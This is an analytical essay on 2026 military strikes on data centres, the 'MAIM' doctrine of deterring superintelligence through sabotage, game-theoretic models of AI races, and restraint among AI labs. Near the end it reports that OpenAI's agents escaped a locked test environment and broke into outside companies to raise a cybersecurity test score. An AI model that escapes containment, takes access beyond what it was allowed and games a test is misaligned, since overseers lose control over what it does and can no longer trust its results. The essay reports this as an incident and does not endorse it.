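In *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, Goldman (2026) writes that the United States struck an Iranian data centre in response to Iran's attacks. Goldman also mentions satellite images of extensive damage at the AWS site in Bahrain.

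Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they wanted to find out how the AWS sites were supporting enemy forces. The American military uses AWS, and it was using Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence work during the war. But American rules require cloud companies to keep government and military data in the United States or on American bases unless they have special permission, and nobody has shown that the Gulf sites had such permission. RUSI thinks Iran could not have known whether military work was running there. Iran probably expected to gain more by frightening investors and disrupting the economies of America's Gulf allies.

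### What came back and what did not

The strikes in the Gulf damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage. Banks, payment services and delivery apps stopped working. AWS divides each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres, so that customers can keep running if one zone fails. After one zone in Bahrain failed in March, AWS advised customers to move elsewhere. Most had moved by the time a second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

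On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in the Bahrain region or only in one of its three UAE zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) quotes the notices. In Bahrain the loss covered the entire region, although some reports describe the loss as confined to two facilities. Most customers had moved or had backups. More than six months after the first strike, AWS was still replacing equipment in the UAE, and it promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

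In Kyiv, Russia's first September strikes caused little disruption because there was spare capacity. The effects became serious on 23 September, when some 100,000 households in and around the city lost internet service or had trouble with it. Russia also hit some sites again. The provider Cosmonova reported damage on 25 September and a second strike that put its data centre out of operation. Parkovyi, which RTVI describes as the country's largest data centre, closed for good. UNN's *The "Parkovyi" data center in Kyiv has completely ceased operations* (2026) reports that the centre's clients already had their data running at backup sites in the European Union.

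Russia was less well prepared. Yandex, which runs the country's main search engine as well as taxi, payment and cloud services, had practised for the loss of one of its six data centres, but Ukraine hit three in four days. The Russian sites struck in October held about 11% of the country's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Most services were back by 11 November, but the newspaper Kommersant expected full repairs to take up to six months.

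Yandex recovered 97.16% of the affected customer data and permanently lost the rest. Customers who had turned on its backup tools before the strikes lost nothing, and Yandex now turns backup on automatically for new virtual machines, as TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026) reports.

The computers were harder to save than the data. The sites in Sasovo and Vladimir housed the three supercomputers on which Yandex trained its AI models. Because Yandex cooled its servers with outside air, soot from the fires got into them and caused short circuits, according to the Russian investigative outlet T-invariant. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), which summarises that investigation, says that cleaning could take half a year and that replacing the damaged Nvidia A100 chips will take years because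 of sanctions. A Ukrainian outlet has reason to overstate the damage, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* also concludes that Russia will not easily replace the chips.

### Rebuilding plans in the Gulf

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map of its supposed location. The data centre is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Soliman argued in May that the threats had failed because the Gulf still had cheap energy, long-term government investment and a good position between markets. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said his country was "doubling down" on American technology.

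By September the UAE still wanted the computers but was reconsidering where to put them. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the government was revising its plans, and four of them said the 5-gigawatt campus, originally meant to cover ten square miles, would probably become a network of sites around the country. Officials were considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* says that officials might put the most sensitive data inside mountains and that work on the first gigawatt was expected to continue. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said the campus was progressing as planned.

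Spreading capacity across many sites limits what one attack can destroy. If the UAE built 25 sites of 200 megawatts instead of one campus, it would lose 4% of that capacity if one site were destroyed. But it would have more places to defend, and a very large training run needs its chips close together or joined by extremely fast connections.

Soliman thinks air defence is feasible. By 6 May Iran had launched 5,208 drones in the war, and 253 of them, just under 5%, had hit something. But even that hit rate may be too high for a data centre, where a light explosive can do lasting damage. If each drone had the same independent chance of getting through, 14 drones aimed at one site would have about an even chance of hitting it at least once. At common estimates of $20,000 to $50,000 each, those drones would cost $280,000 to $700,000.

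For private owners, the more immediate problem is insurance, which has become much more expensive and is sometimes unavailable. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told Goldman that some clients were reconsidering whether to build, and that technology companies could not pass all the risk to insurers. An uninsured owner bears all of R, so the attacks may have made companies more cautious even where no missile landed.

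### Did exposure restrain anyone?

Both wars were under way before the first of these attacks on commercial sites. AWS had operated in Bahrain since 2019 and in the UAE since 2022, well within Iran's range, but Iran did not bomb its data centres until the United States and Israel were bombing Iran. Iran's earlier restraint is probably better explained by fear of a war with the United States than by concern for Iranian computers, and that fear could no longer hold Iran back once the war had started.

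The war in Ukraine is a harder case for the idea that exposure on both sides prevents attacks. Russia began the systematic attacks on data centres, although it had at least as much to lose as Ukraine. A large part of Russia's digital economy ran on a few Yandex sites, and Russian policy required companies to store data in the country. Ukraine had moved important records abroad. AWS alone held more than 15 petabytes for over 60 Ukrainian organisations, according to Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (2026).

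Russia may have thought that holding back would not keep its own sites safe. Ukrainian drones were already setting fire to its oil refineries and had hit the warehouses of its biggest online shops. Suppose Russia put the chance of losing an asset with an R of 200 at 30% if it left Ukrainian data centres alone and 40% if it attacked them. Attacking would then add 20 to its expected loss, so any gain above 20 would justify the attack. Russia also had a reason to look for new targets. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, linked the campaign to Russian setbacks on the battlefield.

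The timing of Ukraine's attacks suggests that Russia did give something up. Ukraine's drones could reach deep into Russia before October, but its campaign against data centres began only after Russia's did, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine always answered in kind. The two sides may have had a loose unspoken limit, which Russia broke. If so, the limit had not fully protected data centres. Ukrainian hackers had wiped data at a Russian centre linked to the military in 2024, and Russian fire had damaged an important data centre in Kyiv in July 2026. Zelensky also had reason to present the strikes as a reply even if Ukraine had already planned them.

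Retaliation and threats have deterred little in the Gulf, where the danger to data centres rose and fell with the war as a whole. If the strike on Bank Sepah was a reply to the attacks of 1 March, it did not protect AWS, which Iran hit again three weeks later. In April the Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked AWS in Bahrain because the United States and Israel had ignored a warning, and they threatened worse if the strikes on Iran continued, according to China Daily (2026). In July American forces bombed more than 80 targets in Iran after attacks on merchant ships, and President Trump suspended the cease-fire. Iran then claimed new strikes on the same AWS region. By mid-October the fighting had paused again, and Iran's security chief was warning that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if it resumed.

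It is harder to judge whether Ukraine's retaliation worked. Even a complete halt in Russian strikes after October would be weak evidence that it did, because Russia might have stopped because it had few targets left rather than because it was deterred. RTVI quotes an employee of one of Ukraine's largest data centres as saying that Russia had already hit all of them.

Iran's computing sector was small, so a threat to retaliate in kind would have been weak. But Russia's example suggests that a larger Iranian sector might not have prevented the attacks. The United States could also punish Iran in many other ways, and was already doing so. Having few data centres of its own probably made data centres more attractive targets to Iran, but it was probably not the main reason Iran struck.

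Much of the loss also fell on people who had no say in the war. AWS lost equipment, and banks and businesses in Bahrain and the UAE lost services and data. The American and Israeli governments, which decided whether to keep bombing Iran, bore little of the loss directly. Iran was trying to influence them through their allies and American companies, but an outage at a bank in Dubai was apparently too minor to make governments at war change course.

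Electric power may be a contrasting case, because each side could badly damage something the other could hardly live without. Trump had threatened Iran's power stations, and Iran would almost certainly have hit Gulf energy facilities in return, but Soliman wrote in May that this exchange had not happened. In July, Iran accused the United States of bombing the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, which was still under construction, and said it had fired cruise missiles at AWS in Bahrain in response. Iran may have chosen a data centre to avoid starting an exchange of attacks on power stations, or because the building was large, poorly defended and one it had hit before.

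None of these attacks is known to have hit a frontier training run. A university close to the Kremlin estimated that Russia was three to five years behind the United States and China in AI. Yandex's three supercomputers had fewer than 4,000 A100 chips in total when the company introduced them in 2021, whereas xAI opened its Memphis site with 100,000 newer chips. The AWS sites in the Gulf provided general cloud computing, and Sberbank's data centre in Balakovo was still under construction. A strike on Stargate UAE would have been closer to an attack on frontier training, but Iran is not reported to have struck it, and its first 200 megawatts were not due until later in the year.

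## Deterrence by threatened sabotage between states

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that states would threaten to attack a rival's data centres to stop it from using AI to dominate everyone else. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares data for training models. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The data-centre attacks of 2026 started a year after the paper, in wars that had begun over other things.

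### What MAIM would deter

In their account, a state bids for dominance when it tries to be the only one with *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. This endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the system. If it keeps control, it could use the system to invent weapons that nobody can resist, perhaps including ways to find hidden missile submarines. If it loses control, the system may endanger everyone, including the state that built it.

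They most want to deter an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research 100 times as fast as a person. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, six months of research would equal five years at the old pace, and a small lead could grow too large for any rival to close.

The threats escalate. A state first spies on the rival's project, then secretly spoils its training runs or steals its model. If that fails, it moves to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres or their power stations, and finally to a wider conflict that threatens things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes would probably be unnecessary. They also think the target could do little to protect itself, because a data centre above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles and one deep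 underground would take three to five times as long to build.

On this view MAIM already exists, because the great powers can already sabotage each other's AI projects and only have to recognise it. Keeping it stable is harder. Each side's projects have to stay exposed to attack, so Hendrycks and colleagues want an understanding that neither will fortify its data centres, similar to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Each side also has to know how the other would respond at each stage of escalation, so that it does not mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war. Inspectors would help to distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend building data centres far from cities and keeping terrorists and rogue regimes from getting large numbers of chips. They hope the standoff will give states time to agree on a safer way to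 develop AI, but do not expect it to last for decades.

Schelling wanted each side's missiles to be safe from attack, whereas MAIM depends on each side's AI projects being vulnerable to it. The two are compatible as long as the missiles and hackers that would carry out an attack are located away from the AI projects. A state that destroys its rival's data centre can then still lose its own, so neither side gains much by striking first. That would change if an AI system could disable the rival's missiles or shut out its hackers, so under MAIM states have to stop such a system before anyone finishes it.

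### Seeing what a rival is doing

A state cannot deter a project by threatening it if the project's owners expect to keep it secret. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that counting chips and data centres is a poor way to measure progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones, partly because of better algorithms. Senior officials in Washington said it had surprised them. A breakthrough might also come too fast for anyone to react, or in one of many scattered laboratories. And a spy who can measure a rival's progress may also be able to steal its technology, so each side has reason to treat the other's monitoring as hostile.

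Arnold worries about false alarms as well as missed warnings. Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if bids for dominance were rare. Suppose 5 of 100 large projects are such bids, and a spy agency flags 90% of the bids but also 10% of the harmless projects. On average it would raise 14 alarms, more than nine of them false.

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered the critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), published in a magazine that Hendrycks edits. They agree that poor visibility could lead to a mistaken attack, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. MAIM at least includes inspections, which they think states would accept to avoid sabotage.

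David Abecassis had already found that argument circular in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to frontier AI. A state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but it can't get inspections without a working threat. It could break the circle by threatening something else the rival values, but the rival would probably resist this as blackmail.

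States can learn a good deal about each other's AI projects even without inspectors. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide easily, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax. But Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate than American ones. If so, China can monitor American projects better than the United States can monitor Chinese ones, and the United States is more likely to act on a false alarm.

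### Knowing where the line is

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves through many small steps. In their April 2025 critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask at which step China would be expected to act. A state could advance a little at a time without ever giving its rival a clear reason to attack.

A ban on intelligence recursion does not fully solve this. As MIRI's essay points out, developers can get closer to automated research without aiming for it, because a model that programs better is also more useful for building AI. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model can do, and they often find ways to improve models after training. Once a state has AI that can do research alone, it may be very close to a decisive advantage, leaving its rivals little time to respond.

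Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without an exact threshold for retaliation. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, but they have never specified how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Rivals could make the threshold clearer through regular talks. If talks failed, a small act of sabotage would serve as a warning.

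The power grid is an easier case than AI research because everyone can tell a blackout from a normal day, so an attacker knows it is doing something extraordinary even if it does not know the penalty. AI companies, by contrast, do AI research every day. "No research without people" is simple enough to be one of Schelling's tacit limits, like "no gas", but gas was visible on the battlefield. An outsider could hardly tell if a laboratory kept a few people signing off on work they barely followed. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the early stages of this feedback, in which AI helps build AI, may already have begun because AI coding agents have become so important to the work.

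### Delay or defeat

MAIM deters mainly by denial, but Abecassis doubts that sabotage can make a project's failure certain enough to deter. If someone corrupts a training run, the developer can return to an earlier copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but both carried on, though more slowly.

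In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a related problem. A state threatened with sabotage loses its project whether it gives the project up or defies the threat and is sabotaged. It loses nearly as much either way, so it may as well try to complete the project.

The more a state values superintelligence, the more reliable sabotage must be to deter it. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, its project costs 10, and the project has an even chance of success if nobody interferes. The state should go ahead unless sabotage works more than 80% of the time. If superintelligence is worth 1,000, sabotage has to work more than 98% of the time. A rival with less reliable methods would have to threaten a loss beyond the project itself, which is deterrence by punishment and much more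 dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is useful even against a state that will not stop. The state has to spend research money on protection, and it may switch to methods that alarm its rivals less. If it ignores repeated warnings, it also shows what it intends.

The critics may be setting too high a standard. China only has to keep the United States from being the sole country with superintelligence, not from ever building it. Wildeford and Delaney put the American lead at about six months in the spring of 2025, so a delay of that length would have erased it. The strikes of 2026 put some data centres out of action for at least that long, though none of those was a well-defended frontier project.

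Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) conclude in *Against racing to AGI* that sabotage can slow AI down but is unlikely to stop it permanently, because algorithms and chips would keep improving while the largest data centres were under threat. Eventually a developer might be able to train a dangerous system without a large data centre, and its rivals would have no obvious target.

### The danger of escalation

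The victim of sabotage may retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be more provocative. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If the United States expects them to make that choice, China's threat of sabotage does not deter it.

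Wildeford and Delaney also object that a state may not know who attacked it, which would make retaliation difficult. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A developer that expects someone to sabotage its project has reason to hold back even if it will never learn who did it. This is a good answer for deterrence, but uncertainty about the attacker makes escalation more of a worry, because a state may hit back at the wrong country.

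Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this confuses self-defence with aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one coercing others. They expect opinion to change as officials come to understand the danger, and observe that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But most governments still regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war.

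*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might lead a state to attack before a rival develops *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across cognitive tasks. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, summarized the paper's answer as that a state might attack if people believe in powerful AI. MAIM depends on the same belief, since leaders who doubt that superintelligence is possible will not make the threat or take it seriously, but leaders who are convinced of it also have the strongest reason to start a preventive war.

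Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

Better computer security could make MAIM more dangerous. If laboratories used AI to find and repair their own weaknesses, spies and hackers might no longer get in. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the threat would then rest on missiles alone. A state that misread its rival's plans would have no milder way to respond.

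Some critics propose alternatives. Abecassis suggests drawing the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Outsiders could see both, but states would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes relying on "mutual restraint, assurance, and resilience" instead of threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on surviving whatever a rival's AI might do. A country that could survive it would have less to fear from waiting, and so less reason to attack.

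### Whether a shared catastrophe deters

The project's makers already risk losing control of it, and MAIM adds the threat of sabotage by rival states. Models of the race disagree about whether the risk of losing control would restrain states without that threat.

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon consider two equal rivals. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. They find that restraint becomes stable once the expected loss from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, exceeds the first mover's gain. For example, a state that would gain 30 by racing alone will race if doing so adds 20 to its expected loss from misaligned AI. If racing adds 40, the state would rather hold back, provided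 it expects its rival to do the same.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Two states are each able to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and yields V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each side D. The average results are:

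Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state deploys when leading is better than following. A catastrophe would hurt a follower as much as the leader, so the term (1 − π)D appears in both lines and cancels. If the winner takes everything, S is zero and a state deploys as soon as V exceeds I/π, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

For comparison, Tan considers a nuclear standoff in which each side could retaliate. Here π is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, and D is the cost of retaliation if it does not. A state that waits stays at peace and gets about zero. It therefore attacks only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is above zero, which means that the prize has to exceed

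V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

D stays in this formula because waiting avoids the disaster. In the AI race, Tan assumes, waiting only lets the rival cause it.

The two formulas are the cases w = 0 and w = 1 of a more general one, where w is the chance that the rival will not deploy if this side waits, either because it holds back or because somebody stops it. The waiting side then faces the catastrophe with chance (1 − w)(1 − π). If S is still zero and a side that decides to deploy does so before its rival, the threshold is (I + w(1 − π)D)/π. The table uses I = 10 and π = 0.8.

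| Cost of catastrophe to each side (D) | Rival certain to deploy (w = 0) | Even chance (w = 0.5) | Rival certain not to deploy (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 137.5 | 262.5 |

Tan's race is the column for w = 0, and the nuclear formula gives the column for w = 1. Suppose V is 30. When D is 100, a state prefers to wait only if it is more than 70% sure that its rival will not deploy. When D is 1,000, that threshold falls to 7%. A larger catastrophe therefore deters, as long as each side sees some real chance that the other will not go ahead. Sabotage could provide that chance. If a state can stop its rival's project, it can risk waiting, and a larger catastrophe gives it more reason to wait.

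Tan assumes that the rival will deploy, and defends this assumption by distinguishing two stages. Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, when a state can still decide whether to enter. Tan models a race already under way, in which each side expects the other to keep going. This may accurately describe the last weeks before a breakthrough, but it is much harder to justify over years of development, when states can watch each other, negotiate and change course.

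At D = 100, a state that was sure its rival would not deploy would wait to deploy until V reached 37.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region" because a state in that range deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. The range grows with D. A planner who cared about both states would count the catastrophe twice and wait until V reached 62.5.

Fear of catastrophe can speed up the race if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a state thinks it has an 80% chance of building a safe system and its rival has a 60% chance. If D is 100 and the rival is certain to deploy, deploying first reduces the expected loss by 20, which is more than the cost of 10. The state would therefore deploy even if the AI were worth nothing to it. For this reason, Tan expects that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless governments responded by changing the rewards,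 such as by guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize. In the example, a 40% share would raise the threshold to the planner's 62.5. But the commitment problem arises again, because a state that had just won decisive power would have to keep that promise.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also reject the prisoner's dilemma. They call the race a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to racing but will hold back only if it trusts the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the disagreement as payoffs. In the version they attribute to supporters of racing, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. They think that winning may not bring domination and that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit, so they lower the 4 to 3 and the 2 to 1. Racing alone then has the same payoff as mutual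 restraint, but a state with any doubt about its rival would still do slightly better by racing. Their case for restraint therefore depends on changing what the rival will do, through cooperation and perhaps through deterrence.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

In May 2026, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argued in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a state might stop racing for purely selfish reasons. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. A state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which harms both states, while a state that wins after pausing has no such risk. Pausing lowers a state's chance of winning, but a state that pauses while an equal rival races still wins 18% of the time if the outcome depends closely on ability.

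Their formulas give the thresholds below for a winner-take-all contest of that kind. A loss of 1 equals the value of winning safely. The leading state has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| Smallest loss from uncontrolled AI at which a state will | Equal rivals | State in the lead | State behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to a pause if its rival also pauses | 1.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
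| Pause even if its rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

If two equal rivals put the loss at 1, both race. At 5, each pauses if it trusts the other to do the same, and at 10 each pauses regardless. If the rivals are unequal and put the loss at 3, the leading state pauses whatever the other does, because it will probably win anyway and wants to win safely. The state behind races, because taking risks is its best chance of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion".

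Both sides accept a pause more readily when the result of the race is harder to predict or the winner's prize is smaller. Doubling the uncertainty in the model lowers the thresholds for equal rivals from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues think leaders increasingly fear a loss of control, and they cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several governments have founded. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not that any government puts the harm from losing control at several times the value of winning.

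The pause in the model is also weaker than a moratorium, because two states that pause still go on to build superintelligence safely, and one of them wins. If losing would leave a state at its rival's mercy even when the superintelligence is safe, that state has more to fear from a pause than the word suggests.

| | What a state expects if it holds back | Does holding back make catastrophe less likely? | Does a larger catastrophe deter? |
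|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Its rival may hold back too | Yes | Yes, once the expected cost exceeds the first mover's gain |
| Tan | Its rival deploys | No | No |
| Roussel and colleagues | Its rival may race, but the state can still win | Yes | Yes, at a higher level for the state behind |

The models differ most over whether a state can reduce the danger by holding back. It cannot if its rival will take the same risk anyway. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, likewise finds that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. Whether holding back reduces the danger depends largely on what real governments believe about each other, which none of these models establishes.

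### What the United States and China could each lose

The United States has far more computing power to lose than China. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the capacity of the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15%, though its records were incomplete. But attacks that destroyed equal amounts of capacity on each side would hurt China more. If each country lost 5% of the original world total, the United States would have 70% of that total left and China 10%, and the American advantage would grow from 5:1 to 7:1. To keep the ratio the same, China would have to destroy five times as much capacity as it lost.

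American companies and officials also depend more on staying ahead. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and the administration's aim of global AI dominance. They see little sign, at least in public, that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start trying. So at present, MAIM is mainly a threat China could make against American projects. China could also steal an American model, which would remove much of the American lead without damaging anything.

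American developers would find a data centre's power connection hard to replace, while Chinese developers would have more trouble replacing the chips. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and builds quickly, but its factories cannot match the best foreign chips, and American export rules limit what it can buy. A lost chip may therefore have a larger R in China than in the United States. Washington has relaxed the export rules at times, for instance by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200, and each further relaxation would reduce China's R.

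A war over Taiwan would change this calculation, because the United States could lose its main source of new chips just when it needed replacements. Its R is low only while the conflict stays limited, so Washington has a reason to keep any exchange of sabotage at a low level of escalation.

The United States and China discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026. After the first, in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Training runs often fail for no obvious reason, so a government could use such a channel to ask about a failure before treating it as sabotage.

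In November, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this. A written commitment would still have covered the use of AI in war rather than research done without people, which MAIM is mainly meant to deter.

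## Restraint between competing AI companies

Sabotaging a competitor's training run is a crime, so AI companies cannot openly threaten each other as states can. They have lawful ways to hurt a rival, but most of these also hurt the company that uses them.

| What a company can do | What its rival may lose | What it costs the company |
|---|---|---|
| Cut prices | Customers or revenue | Revenue on its own existing sales |
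| Hire away staff | Expertise | High pay, and bids for its own staff in return |
| Sue | Money, time or the right to sell a product | Legal fees and perhaps a countersuit |
| Withdraw access to its models or computers | A supplier | A customer |
| Release a model sooner | Its lead | Time for testing |

Companies have tried all of these. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% in June 2025. That August, Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms of service. In September, xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to get trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. In December, soon after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later.

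An early release probably does the most harm to rival companies, because a company has no backup if it loses its lead. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that each week of holding back gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers with a better model. Early release is also the most dangerous for everyone else, because the company may have saved time by cutting safety testing.

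### Holding back in many markets at once

Companies that compete in several markets may avoid a fight in one because a rival could respond in all the others. Economists call this *mutual forbearance*. Corwin Edwards described it in the 1950s, and in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (1990), Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston worked out when it makes a difference.

Suppose two companies share two markets, and each market yields 100 a year as long as both companies keep their prices up. A company that undercuts the other takes the whole 100 for a year, and then a price war leaves both with nothing. Each company values next year's earnings at 60% of this year's, so a steady income is worth 2.5 times its yearly amount. One company has 80% of the first market and 20% of the second, and its rival has the reverse.

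| | Worth of holding back | Worth of undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| Market where the company has 80% | 200 | 100 |
| Market where the company has 20% | 50 | 100 |
| Both markets together | 250 | 200 |

If the markets were separate, each company would undercut the other where its own share was small. But if undercutting in one market starts a price war in both, each company holds back in both, because it would be risking the market where its share is large.

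Contact in more markets does not always help companies hold back. If each company had half of each market, holding back would be worth 125 in each market and undercutting would be worth 100. Combining the markets doubles both figures, so the better choice stays the same. Bernheim and Whinston showed that contact makes no difference when companies and markets are identical and costs per unit are constant. Contact helps when a company has more reason than it needs to hold back in one market and too little in another. Both companies must also care enough about future earnings. If each valued next year's earnings at only 40% of this year's, holding back in both markets would be worth 167, less than the 200 from undercutting.

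The best-known measurements come from airlines. Evans and Kessides (1994) studied the 1,000 largest American routes from 1984 to 1988 and found higher fares where the airlines also competed with each other on many other routes. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of such contact raised fares by about 5%. Ciliberto and Williams (2014) found that airlines with little contact did not cooperate on fares, while those with a great deal of contact coordinated them almost perfectly.

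The leading AI companies also compete in several markets, including chatbots, programming tools and services for businesses, and some supply each other. Anthropic is a major customer for Elon Musk's data-centre capacity, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Each could hurt the other by ending the arrangement. But an AI company can't see what its rivals are training, whereas an airline can see a rival's new fare and match it within hours. If a company expects that whoever automates AI research first will win everything, it also has little reason to protect next year's sales.

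Speeding up AI development is also harder to deter than cutting fares. An airline can deter a rival's price cut by threatening a price war that it would otherwise avoid. The obvious punishment for an AI company that speeds up is for its rivals to speed up too, which the company probably expects them to do anyway.

### The slowdown of autumn 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment. They had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the company Modal Labs to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman paused training at OpenAI as a result. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Kahn (2026). Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI also took engineers off a quarter of its production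 projects to work on security.

Late in July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research worldwide. In their open letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They wanted tools for a future slowdown and did not ask for an immediate one.

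On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, calling for AI models' capabilities to improve more slowly (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that governments seek an understanding with China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access.

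Within nine hours, the heads of three competitors had endorsed the essay. Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). None named a speed or a date. Altman did promise to admit evaluators and put off OpenAI's stock-market listing, saying the company could do the safety work better if it stayed private.

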